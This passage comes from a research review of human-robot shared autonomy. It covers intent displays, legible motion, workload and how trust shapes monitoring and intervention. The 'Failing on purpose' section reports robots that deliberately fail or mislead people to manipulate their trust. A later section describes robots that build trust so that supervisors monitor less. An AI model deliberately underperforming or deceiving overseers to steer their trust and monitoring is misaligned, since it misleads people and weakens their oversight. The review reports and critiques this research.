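The researchers use "corrective inputs" to mean changes in the inferred goal, not joystick commands. Someone could push the joystick throughout a task without changing the inferred goal, and the goal can also change without a deliberate correction. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), the group's earlier description of the system, gives the arm's closeness to an object a weight of 0.7 and its agreement with the person's command a weight of 0.3. Moving past one object to reach another might therefore be enough to change the inferred goal. Since the system worked the same way with and without feedback, the reduction still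 suggests that people steered more clearly towards what they wanted, but it does not show that they steered less.

The two experiments are therefore compatible. Seeing the goal may help a person and a robot agree on it, but people may also need to see the path before they hand over control. Hoegerman and colleagues found that people steered less when they saw only percentages for the goals, but the laboratory task was simple, and the arm's route to a cube on a table may have needed little explanation.

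### Does a display divide attention?

Someone who looks at a screen to see what the robot has inferred may miss what the arm is doing. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to explicit displays in general, and propose that the robot communicate through its motion instead.

Mullen and colleagues studied divided attention directly. Ten people steered a robot arm through four tasks while playing a game that required keeping a mouse pointer on a moving target. The game's screen stood at right angles to the robot, so they could not watch both at once. They received information about the robot's belief on the game's screen, through an augmented-reality headset, through a wristband that squeezed and vibrated, or through the headset and wristband together.

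The wristband signalled only when the robot needed help. For each possible goal, the software calculated how much worse the robot's next move would be than the best move towards that goal. It then averaged these losses, weighting each by the goal's estimated probability. When a robot carrying a cup is far from a set of shelves, nearly the same movement works for every shelf, so the average loss is small. Near the shelves, the paths diverge and the loss grows. When the average loss passed a threshold, the wristband vibrated in a pattern that suggested which way to steer, such as up or down.

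Augmented reality alone did not significantly reduce joystick time compared with the screen (p = 0.55) or the wristband (p = 0.93). People scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband, and they steered least when they had both the wristband and augmented reality. The screen also displayed a text alert when the robot needed help, so the wristband probably helped by reaching people who were absorbed in the game. Every condition included some feedback, so the experiment did not test whether a display is better than none.

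Speech also reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it can interrupt them. One participant in the 2026 experiment by Belsare and colleagues called the spoken probabilities "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Others liked the brief announcements because they could keep their eyes on the robot. People could ignore what they didn't need on the tablet, and one said they hadn't looked at the labels or numbers in the cluttered sorting task. For that task, 48% preferred the single box and 16% preferred the full set of probabilities. For the simpler shelving task, 24% preferred the single box and 52% preferred the full set.

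Designers can also put the information where people are already looking. In *From Novice to Skilled*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023) attached red and green lights to a drone that 29 people flew with computer assistance. The software had learned to use red to make simulated pilots steer less and green to make them start the next step. Nobody told the human pilots what the colours meant. With the lights, they finished inspections in 19% less time and flew 18% less distance, but their landings did not improve significantly. A headset that marked the drone's position without showing the software's intentions brought no significant improvement in either task. The lights were partly instructions, so pilots may have benefited from knowing what to do as well as from knowing what the software intended.

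*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed how the arm responded to commands instead of using a display. When the software's estimate of the goal was uncertain, the arm responded sluggishly if the person steered away from the most likely goal. When the estimate was more certain, a spring-like force guided the arm. Twelve people used the system with both a joystick and a force-feedback device. They finished faster than with ordinary shared control, and their commands agreed more closely with the robot's. When participants switched back and forth between goals, ordinary shared control produced more disagreement than no assistance.

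The guiding force moved the arm as well as giving the person information, so part of the improvement may have come from the physical help. A display of percentages changes only what the person knows, so it better isolates the effect of transparency.

Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, argue that images placed in the workspace can save people from repeatedly looking away to a screen, but warn against filling the workspace with planning information. Mullen and colleagues found that augmented reality did not help people who were looking at something else, which supports that warning.

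### Less steering and mental workload

These studies give much better evidence about what people did with the controls than about how hard they had to think.

| Study | Main measure of control or performance | Measure of mental workload |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Szafir (2020) | Share of movement without user input | None |
| Mullen and colleagues (2021) | Joystick time | Score in a competing game |
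| Backman and colleagues (2023) | Flying time and distance | NASA-TLX |
| Hoegerman and colleagues (2024) | Choice to let go; amount of input | None |
| Belsare and colleagues (2026) | Changes in the inferred goal | None |
| Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) | Completion time; disagreement between commands | None |

The game score in Mullen and colleagues' experiment is a useful but indirect measure of workload. With both devices, people steered less and scored higher than with the screen, so they did not simply neglect one task for the other. The studies that did not measure workload do not show whether people who steered less also had less to think about.

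In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) compared three measures of workload as a robot took over more of the steering. Twenty-four people guided a robot arm along a moving path while tapping a memorised rhythm. They could see the path, so the robot had no hidden goal to reveal. When the robot's share of control rose from 0–20% to 60–80%, scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire fell sharply (p < 0.001). But tapping accuracy did not improve significantly, and a workload index based on pupil size barely changed (p = 0.77). The ten-second trials may have been too short for the tapping and pupil measures to detect a real change. Alternatively, the questionnaire scores may have fallen because the task took less physical effort and went better.

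Extra information can also speed up work without making it feel easier. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) tested a display that showed people the position a controller was pulling a remote robot arm towards, which is normally hidden. People worked faster with the display, but their workload ratings did not change significantly.

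## Does motion that is easy to read reduce a person's effort?

A robot arm can also use its path to show people which goal it has inferred. Showing the goal early could reduce their effort, but it usually makes the path longer than necessary, and the detours may surprise people and increase their effort.

### Predictable and legible motion as probabilities

Dragan and colleagues based their 2013 definitions on two opposite inferences, from goal to path and from path to goal. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, write the difference as two probabilities. The most predictable path is the one with the highest

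P(path | goal),

the probability of the path given the goal. The most legible path is the one with the highest

P(goal | path so far).

Bayes' rule links predictability and legibility, but legibility also depends on what other goals the robot might have, so a straight reach can be predictable without being legible.

To calculate these probabilities, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, assume that observers expect robots to be efficient. Every path has a cost, and cheaper paths are more probable. After watching part of a path, the observer's belief in each goal is

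P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost) × P(goal),

where

extra cost = cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal.

The bigger the detour the robot would have made if it were heading for a particular goal, the less likely that goal is.

Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of two cups that stand 8 cm apart, and the robot wants the right-hand one. If cost is simply path length in centimetres and both cups are equally likely at first, the formula gives these results once the hand has moved 10 cm forward:

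| Sideways position of the hand | Belief in the right-hand cup | Extra length of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm to the right (straight reach) | 57% | 0 cm |
| 5 cm to the right | 79% | 1.0 cm |
| 15 cm to the right | 97% | 9.8 cm |

The straight reach is the most predictable because it is the shortest, but an observer can do little better than guess its goal. A curved reach one centimetre longer makes the goal much clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole path's legibility by averaging the observer's belief in the true goal over time, giving early moments more weight because any path makes its goal obvious by the end. Pagliarani and colleagues score a whole path's predictability as the average log-probability of each step given the goal.

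The 15 cm swing is the most legible of the three by the formula, but real observers may disagree. Dragan and Srinivasa capped how far a path could depart from the efficient one and tested the results on novices. Legibility rose up to the cap, but beyond it the motion confused people and they became less confident about the robot's goal. The formula treats only the listed cups as possible goals, whereas a person who sees the arm veer off may suspect a fault or a third target.

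Goyal and colleagues explain that motion is both predictable and legible when an efficient path to one goal would make no sense for any other. If the cups stood at opposite ends of the table, for example, a straight reach toward one of them would have both properties.

### An arm that reveals its guess as it moves

Under shared control, the goal belongs to the person, and the robot's motion has to reveal which goal it has inferred. Planning a whole legible path in advance won't work, because the person may steer at any moment. Liu and colleagues therefore score each possible action separately, at every step of the movement:

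legibility of an action = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | strongest rival).

Here P(action | goal) is the probability that a person who wanted that goal would take this action. The strongest rival is the other goal that makes the action most probable. A score near zero means the action fits both goals about equally well, and a negative score means it fits the rival better.

The robot then chooses the action with the highest value of

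λ × legibility − remaining distance to the inferred goal,

where λ sets how much legibility counts. With λ = 0, the robot takes the direct route, as ordinary shared control does.

In the two-cup example, a 5 cm move straight towards the right-hand cup brings the hand 5.00 cm closer to that cup and 4.89 cm closer to the other, a difference of 0.11 cm. A 5 cm move angled 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead brings it 4.50 cm and 3.94 cm closer, a difference of 0.56 cm. With two goals, the legibility score is proportional to this difference. The angled move therefore scores about five times as high but makes half a centimetre less progress towards the right-hand cup. The robot will choose it if λ is large enough.

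How much of this motion reaches the arm depends on who has control. In Liu and colleagues' system,

robot's share of control = 40% + 40% × confidence factor × nearness factor.

The confidence factor rises from 0 when the robot is 60% sure of the goal to 1 when it is certain. The nearness factor rises from 0 to 1 as the arm approaches the goal. If both are at 0.5, the robot has half the control. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot has full control. This rule was the same with and without legible motion.

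Liu and colleagues first tested the system in a simulation. Twenty people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two objects that were close together and in almost the same direction. Halfway through each of 15 attempts, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood the person's intention and which object it had inferred. Participants later tried each setting once more and rated it out of ten.

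| | Ordinary (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which people thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Attempts in which people named the inferred object correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness rating | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Collaboration rating | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

The 54% accuracy with ordinary assistance is barely better than guessing between two objects, so people learned almost nothing from the robot's motion by the halfway point. Liu and colleagues report that legible motion also reduced average joystick input by 47%. The medium and high legibility settings did not differ significantly in joystick input or in any of the halfway answers. Some people found the high setting intuitive but rated the collaboration lower and complained that the robot was too assertive.

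Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, five times with ordinary assistance and five times with legible assistance (λ = 1). With legible assistance, their average joystick input was 27% lower (14.50 instead of 19.96, p = 0.004), but the average attempt took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91, p < 0.001). The test statistic for time was zero, so no participant was faster on average with legible motion.

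The input measure is an average over each attempt, so it can fall just because the attempt lasts longer. Multiplying average input by average time gives about 198 units of total input with ordinary assistance and 161 with legible assistance, a reduction of about 18%. This is a rough estimate from group averages, since Liu and colleagues do not report the total. It suggests that people did steer less, though not by as much as 27%.

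Ratings of intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25, and ratings of collaboration rose from 5.28 to 8.17. The researchers did not pause the real arm to ask people what it had inferred, because stopping it would have disrupted the task and might have been unsafe. The evidence that people understood the real arm better therefore comes from their ratings of how intuitive it felt.

Liu and colleagues did not measure mental workload in either experiment. A person who lets go early may relax, or may use the extra second to watch the arm closely and check whether they have read its swing correctly.

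The experiments also did not specifically test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. In principle, legible motion should expose the error sooner, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident. Close to the wrong object, a fully confident robot would leave the person only 20% of the control until their commands changed its belief. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that legible assistance could make a wrong guess harder to ignore. Earlier correction is also not certain, since legible motion did not lead to it in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

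Both experiments used only two targets. On a crowded table, swinging away from one object may mean swinging towards another. If one object is behind the other, a sideways swing does little to show which one the robot is reaching for. Liu and colleagues do not resolve either case.

### Inferring a teammate's next move

A person working beside a robot doesn't need to steer it, but may need to know what it is reaching for before starting their own part of the job. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 18 people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot in a mock coffee shop. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect ingredients from the bins of the same colour.

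Each person worked with three kinds of motion: predictable, legible and "functional". Functional motion reaches the cup without hitting anything but may twist and turn on the way. Planning software often produces such paths because it searches for any route that works. The researchers generated several and used the least legible, so functional motion may usually be better than it was in this condition.

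In the main test, the two possible cups for an order stood close together. People identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and they took longest with functional motion. For another order, the possible cups stood far apart, and legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, as the formula implies.

Working out the goal sooner did not clearly speed up the whole task, as total time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). Videos showed that some people who identified the cup early, and so could start sooner, still monitored the robot, looking back at it to make sure, which slowed them down.

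However, the test of total time may have been too weak. Its degrees of freedom (2 and 51) suggest that it treated the 54 results as if they came from different people, although each of the 18 participants worked with all three motions. Fifteen of the 18 finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. If the two were equally fast, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so legible motion probably did save a little time overall.

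In the questionnaires, people tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, which was a direct reach. Their ratings of legibility and predictability were closely correlated (r = 0.91). Some called the direct reach inefficient or wrongly said that it had first headed for the other cup. The researchers then showed videos of both motions to 16 people online, who did not have to infer anything for a task. In about 70% of their choices, these people picked the direct reach as the motion they would have expected.

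People who depend on a robot's motion seem to call it predictable when it is easy to work with, so questionnaire answers are a poor guide to whether predictability, in the formal sense, reduces effort. A study may find that people who rate a robot as more predictable also report less workload because both answers reflect how well the task went.

Unpredictable motion may still hinder people who already know what the robot is reaching for. For two of the four orders, participants knew which cup came next. Even then, one said she was less confident with the functional motion, and the researchers saw others hesitate. But the findings are about how soon people can act on what they see. The experiment did not measure mental workload, and participants could not stop or correct the robot.

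### Does legible motion lower mental demand?

Goyal and colleagues measured workload. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot drove the other way. Each time a person and the robot met, one had to give way. Participants filled in NASA-TLX after about 80 seconds with each kind of robot motion.

The robot used five kinds of motion. In the first, it made its destination as clear as possible. In the second, it chose a passing side at random and signalled it early. In the third, it predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other. In the fourth, called Social Momentum, it reinforced whichever passing side was beginning to emerge from both parties' movements. In the fifth, it only avoided collisions.

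For each encounter, the researchers calculated how long before their closest point the person and the robot were on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance.

| What the robot signalled | Time by which the pass was settled in advance | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 23% |
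| Side the person was less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

Signalling the destination did not help, because pedestrians in a hallway can already tell that an oncoming robot is heading for the other end. The straight route there is both predictable and legible with respect to the destination, but pedestrians don't know which side the robot will pass on. People rated mental demand and frustration higher with the robot that signalled its destination than with either of the two that adapted to them.

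The robot that signalled the side the person was less likely to take also received lower ratings for mental demand and frustration than the robot that signalled nothing (p < 0.05 for both). This is direct evidence that changing how a robot moves can lower mental demand, but it is less clear that legibility was the reason. The robot that signalled a random side settled the pass almost a second earlier than the one that signalled nothing, yet people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any scale. One participant complained that the random-side robot did not adapt to their way of walking. The adaptive robots were easier to read, but they also kept out of people's way, and people may have been responding to that.

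Participants also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going. Those ratings did not differ significantly between the five kinds of motion, perhaps because the destination was always obvious.

Adaptation also helped in earlier work with robot arms. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) reports that teams worked more fluently, and workers were more satisfied, when a robot adapted its motion to the person nearby. A robot that plans around a worker's arm leaves the worker fewer conflicts to resolve, even if the worker can't read its intentions.

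In Goyal and colleagues' second study, another 45 people did the hallway task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only the two adaptive robots and the one that signalled nothing. They rated mental demand at 8.58 on average on the 21-point scale, compared with 4.14 for people who had only walked. The type of motion now made no significant difference to any rating. But people and the adaptive robots still settled how to pass each other earlier, 2.35 and 1.78 seconds in advance, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing.

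The listening task may have demanded so much attention that people barely noticed differences in the robot's motion. Because 91% of participants answered every question about the passage correctly, their answers could hardly reveal a difference in workload that the ratings missed. Someone preoccupied with avoiding the robot should understand less of the passage, but the questions were too easy for most participants to show such an effect.

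### Strain beside industrial robots

On a factory floor, people often know the robot's next move because it repeats the same job. Legibility then matters less, and predictability should matter more. Few experiments have isolated predictability, and studies do not always define it the same way. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) score a motion as predictable if it is smooth, with few abrupt changes in acceleration, and as legible if it curves only gently. By that measure, a straight reach would be highly legible, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's formula can favour a path that bends away from the straight line. Campagna and colleagues used the scores to estimate trust, so their work does not show whether predictable or legible motion reduces workload.

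A 2017 virtual reality experiment varied an industrial robot's speed and the predictability of its path. People performed worse when the path was less predictable. Faster movement raised their ratings of workload and anxiety. An unpredictable path may therefore reduce performance without making people feel, or at least report, a heavier workload.

Most other experiments have varied speed and distance. Pereira, Arruda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Physical Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*, analysed data from 21 people who checked the expiry dates of cans and set them out in order so that a robot arm could shelve them. The arm moved at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 metres per second, and the cans stood either within elbow reach or at full arm's length. At the highest speed, people reported significantly more time pressure, mental effort and stress, and made more errors. Distance alone had no significant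 effect on overall workload (p = 0.942), although the fast arm was most demanding when it was near.

The researchers also recorded blood oxygen at the front of the brain. It rose when people started the task but differed little between the six combinations of speed and distance. Either the measure is too coarse to detect such differences, or the extra load that people reported was mostly time pressure.

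Story and colleagues (2022) also found that workload increased with a robot arm's speed and that distance mattered less, according to Pereira and colleagues. In *The relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 people did an assembly task with a small two-armed robot at low and high speed. At high speed, they felt they could work faster and be more productive, but they reported more workload. The evidence on distance is less consistent. *Ergonomic human-robot collaboration in industry*, a review, describes an assembly experiment in which skin conductance and questionnaire answers indicated more mental strain when the robot moved closer to the worker.

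None of this shows that predictability lowers workload. A faster robot gives people less time to anticipate its movements, but it also sets a faster pace. In the experiment by Pereira and colleagues, the arm followed a regular routine at every speed, and they list the predictability of its path among the factors they did not vary.

The largest of these experiments found no effect on workload. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026), 111 people interacted with a robot arm designed for manufacturing work. The arm predicted where a person's hand was going and moved out of the way. It either sped up or slowed down as it did so, and kept either a short or a long distance. Each person experienced all four combinations and filled in NASA-TLX after each.

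| How the arm avoided the person | Average NASA-TLX score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Slowed down, short distance | 2.56 (1.09) |
| Slowed down, long distance | 2.44 (1.07) |
| Sped up, short distance | 2.50 (1.12) |
| Sped up, long distance | 2.38 (1.06) |

Neither speed (p = 0.353), distance (p = 0.491) nor their combination (p = 0.340) had a significant effect. Weighting the six scales by their importance to each participant did not change this. With 111 people, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation would probably have shown up, so any effect was likely small.

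People judged the arm that slowed down to be more hesitant (p < 0.001), and also weaker, more fragile and rougher. The way a robot moves can evidently change what people think of it without changing how hard they feel they are working.

This result does not contradict the findings on speed. Pereira and colleagues tripled the robot's working speed, whereas Lopez and colleagues changed only how the arm behaved when it had to avoid someone. They did not make the arm erratic, and it gave way to people in all four conditions. Workload was low throughout, which left little room for better motion to reduce it. An average over trials in which the arm behaved well would also miss the effect of a rare surprise. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many ordinary movements, and a worker who has seen one may keep watching the arm long after it returns to normal.

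## How does trust change how often people watch a robot and step in?

A worker who has seen a robot arm shelve fifty cans without dropping one will probably look away sooner than a worker who saw it drop the third. Researchers use the word "trust" for what carries over from one encounter to the next. Many follow Lee and See (2004) in defining it as a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

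A robot's good track record gives people a reason to leave it alone, even if they can't tell what it will do next. Trust could therefore lead people to watch the robot and step in less often without any transparency, and without helping them choose better moments to do either.

### Switching off the automatic pumps

The classic evidence comes from two experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), which used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the pumps on automatic or set the flow by hand. They used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more.

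The operators' trust in the plant's automation depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to separate components. A transparent robot could lose people's trust in the same way if its display reveals small errors that it would have corrected unaided. People may then step in needlessly.

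In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and repeated the procedure with twelve male students. Three let the plant crash, leaving nine for the analysis. Higher trust ratings went with fewer manual pump adjustments (correlation of −0.48) and a larger share of time on automatic (0.31). The calculation counts 324 runs by nine people as independent. Three of the nine used only manual control and three used only automatic, so the correlations may largely reflect lasting differences between people.

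When Lee made the display for the plant's pump erratic instead of accurate, average trust fell from 83 to 75 out of 100, but people did not make significantly more manual adjustments. With only nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

The students kept the pumps on automatic 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original experiment. Lee suggests that people have grown used to automation since the 1980s, and that some students doubted their own skill with the manual controls. People may therefore leave a machine alone even when they have little trust in it, because they have less trust in themselves.

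### From trust to the decision to step in

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) modeled the link between trust and intervention so that a robot could use it in planning. (They are a different group from the one behind the SAT model.) In their task, a robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moves towards an object, the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves.

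The model first updates the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, after each object:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation,

where α and β depend on what just happened. To estimate them, Chen and colleagues showed videos of the robot to 222 people, who rated their trust after every object. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dipped slightly after interventions. Failures did more damage when trust was high. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a related imbalance in earlier research, where a failure changed trust more than a success did.

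Trust then determines b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with a particular object:

b = S(γ × trust + η).

The function S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and each object has its own γ and η. Finally, the belief and the stakes determine what the person does:

chance of leaving the robot alone = S(b × payoff for success + (1 − b) × payoff for failure).

If the robot moves the glass safely, the team earns 3 points. If it drops the glass, the team loses 9. An intervention earns nothing. Leaving the robot alone is therefore worth

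3b − 9(1 − b) = 12b − 9

on average, which is positive only if b is above 0.75. For the can, success earns 2 points and failure costs 4, so the threshold is 0.67. A bottle earns 1 point, and dropping it costs nothing because it is sealed. The rule gives these chances of intervening:

| Belief that the robot will succeed | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 38% | 50% |
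| 0.90 | 29% | 20% | 14% |

If someone's belief that the robot can succeed rises from 0.5 to 0.9, interventions on the glass nearly disappear, but those on the bottle barely change. The rule also allows for inconsistent choices, so someone certain that the robot could move a bottle would still take it 27% of the time, although leaving it to the robot could only help.

In this model, b depends only on the object and the person's trust, not on evidence about the current attempt. A display showing how firmly the gripper is holding the glass could raise b for this glass without changing the person's general trust in the robot. It could also lower b when the grip is poor, which a good record cannot do.

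The trust score partly measures predictability. Chen and colleagues averaged the answers to four questions, one of which asked to what extent people could predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment.

Their model predicted people's choices only slightly better than a version in which b never changed, with log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40 (higher is better). The trust model had two adjustable numbers per object for turning trust into belief, while the simpler one had a single fixed belief. If both scores come from the data used to fit the models, a standard correction for the three extra numbers would cancel almost all of the advantage.

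### Moving the safe objects first

Chen and colleagues then compared two robots that never failed. One ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The other used the model and moved the bottles first and the glass last. In the online experiment, 201 people watched videos and chose when to intervene, while 20 people worked with a real arm in the laboratory.

| Reduction in interventions with the trust-aware robot | Online | Real robot |
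|---|---|---|
| Can | 54% | 100% |
| Glass | 31% | 71% |

Teams also scored significantly more points with the trust-aware robot in both experiments (p = 0.006 and p = 0.004). The robot always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. The experiments therefore show a fall in f, the share of correct actions that people interrupt, but cannot show whether h, the share of errors that people correct, changed.

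The 71% figure comes from only ten people in each group, so it must mean that seven people took the glass from one robot and two took it from the other. An exact test of those counts gives p = 0.07, so the online result is stronger evidence about the glass.

Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who saw the robot move the glass first gained a lot of trust at once. The average also doesn't show how much people trusted the arm at the key moment, when it reached for the glass. By then, one group had had the chance to see it handle four objects, and the other had seen none.

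These experiments changed the order of the work, not what the robot revealed about its intentions. They show that people interrupt a risky action less often after they have seen safe ones succeed. Whether the robot needed a model of trust to get this effect is still unknown, because a designer could have chosen the same order with the rule "start with whatever matters least if it breaks", and nobody tested the model against that rule.

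### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. Letting that robot handle the glass loses an average of 7.8 points, so the person should intervene. The planner therefore made the robot reach for the glass first, while trust was lowest.

They then let the simulated robot fail on purpose, and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The best plan now began with the can, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person intervened, the robot assumed trust was low and later went for the glass. If the person left it alone, the robot dropped bottles on purpose until trust had fallen, and only then reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged a score of −1.36, against −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximise trust.

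The can makes a good test because wary and confident people treat it differently, and dropping it costs less than dropping the glass. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that a person's b is 0.5 or 0.9. An intervention on the can raises the probability that the person is wary from 50% to

0.73 / (0.73 + 0.20) = 79%.

Intervening on a bottle would raise it only to 57%. Intervening on the glass would raise it to 87%, but if the person did not intervene, the robot would probably break the glass.

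In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) tested deliberate robot failure with 65 participants, who watched videos of a robot passing dirty kitchen utensils. Each time, they decided whether to let the robot pass the utensil or fetch it themselves. The robot could safely pass a spatula, a whisk and scissors but would always drop the knife, and it did not tell participants this.

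For one group, the robot passed the first three utensils without trouble unless someone intervened. The other group's robot used a language model to predict what people would do. If someone had not intervened when it passed the spatula and the whisk, it deliberately held out the wrong end of the scissors.

In the first group, 21 of 33 people let the robot pass the knife, compared with 9 of 32 in the second. The rate of needed interventions therefore rose from 36% to 72%, and average scores improved from −4.24 to −1.88 (p = 0.042). Of the 20 people who saw the robot fail with the scissors, 18 fetched the knife themselves.

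This is an increase in h, so here more intervention meant better supervision. But people also learned something false, since the robot could handle scissors well. They might later interrupt it needlessly whenever it picked up a pair. A spoken warning about the knife might have worked equally well without misleading anyone. Zhang and Soh mention speech as an option for future work but did not test it.

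### What an intervention reveals about trust

Contrary to the plan, five people in the second group fetched the whisk themselves. The robot inferred that they already distrusted it and offered the knife straight away, and all five let the robot pass it. They explained that the whisk's short handle had made it look hard to pass, while the knife's handle resembled the spatula's. The robot had mistaken their doubt about its ability with one object for a general lack of trust.

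Any system that estimates trust from interventions can get it wrong, because people also step in for reasons unrelated to trust. OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek introduced in 2015, should be less prone to this because it also uses the robot's performance and occasional feedback from the person about trust.

Experience is one such reason. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts also guided it away from the places where it failed, whereas less experienced operators often sent it on detours. If a robot treated early intervention as distrust, it might reassure a novice who instead needed to know which obstacles it could handle alone.

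A robot could instead estimate trust from how people move and where they look. Campagna and colleagues included attention to the robot's gripper, estimated from head direction, in their models. Their best model predicted which of two robot movements a person would choose as better for trust, and it was right 84% of the time. It did not predict how much the person trusted the robot. A system that uses attention as a sign of distrust also could not provide independent evidence that trust reduces monitoring.

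### Acting as the supervisor expects

People may also stop a robot because its plan looks wrong, even if it would have worked. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, address this with explicable plans. They score a plan as

explicability = −(distance between the plan and the expected plan),

so a plan that matches expectations exactly scores zero, and stranger plans have larger negative scores.

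When rubble blocks the delivery robot's short corridor, the explicable plan may be to clear it and drive through, even though the long way round is more efficient. Telling the supervisor about the rubble could make the long route explicable. Zahedi and Sreedharan's theory allows for such explanations and includes a penalty for communicating, but their experiment only compared explicable plans with efficient, surprising ones.

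Their model gives the supervisor four levels of trust and assumes that monitoring becomes less likely at each higher level. An explicable plan raises trust by one level. The effect of a surprising plan depends on whether the supervisor watches. If nobody watches, the robot reaches its goal and trust rises. If the supervisor does watch, trust falls, and the supervisor may stop the robot. With m as the probability of monitoring, the expected cost of a surprising plan is

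(1 − m) × cost of the full plan + m × (cost until the stop + penalty for not finishing).

In most of the settings tested, the best policy was for the robot to use explicable plans at the two lower levels of trust and plans that take less effort at the two higher levels. Doing what people expect builds trust, which later lets the robot save effort.

### What happened in the game

Zahedi and Sreedharan recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants chose between monitoring the robot and labelling images for an extra 100 points. They earned another 100 if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. While monitoring, they could stop the robot for 50 points.

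If p is the chance that the robot will succeed, labelling images earns 300p − 100 points on average. Monitoring earns 50 + 50p for someone who stops every bad plan and no good ones, so it earns more than labelling only if p is below 60%. In fact, both kinds of plan would have reached the goal, so every stop was unnecessary, as in the wine glass experiments, and people would have earned the most points by never monitoring.

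The robot had a correct map, and participants saw a different one. In three of the four tasks, the robot's efficient plan was impossible on the participants' map, so they had good reason to stop it. One group had the trust-aware robot. The other groups had a robot that always used explicable plans (ones that match what people expect), always used efficient plans, or chose between the two at random.

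By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, significantly higher than the 0.55 with the random robot and the 0.39 with the one that always surprised people. Trust also grew with the always-explicable robot, and that growth did not differ significantly from the growth in the trust-aware group (p = 0.149).

From the three comparison groups, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated how often people monitored at each level of trust:

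| Trust level | Probability of monitoring |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 72% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 (highest) | 23% |

This agrees with Muir and Moray, but the researchers excluded anyone who monitored in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of the robot. The published statistics imply that about 52 of the 79 participants remained, including 18 of 24 in the trust-aware group and 10 of 18 in the always-explicable group. The excluded people may have been the most trusting, or more interested in labelling images. Either way, a study of how trust affects monitoring should not drop people for monitoring too little. If the estimates come from the remaining participants, they are probably too high, and the drop between levels could be wrong in either direction.

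### Who saves the effort?

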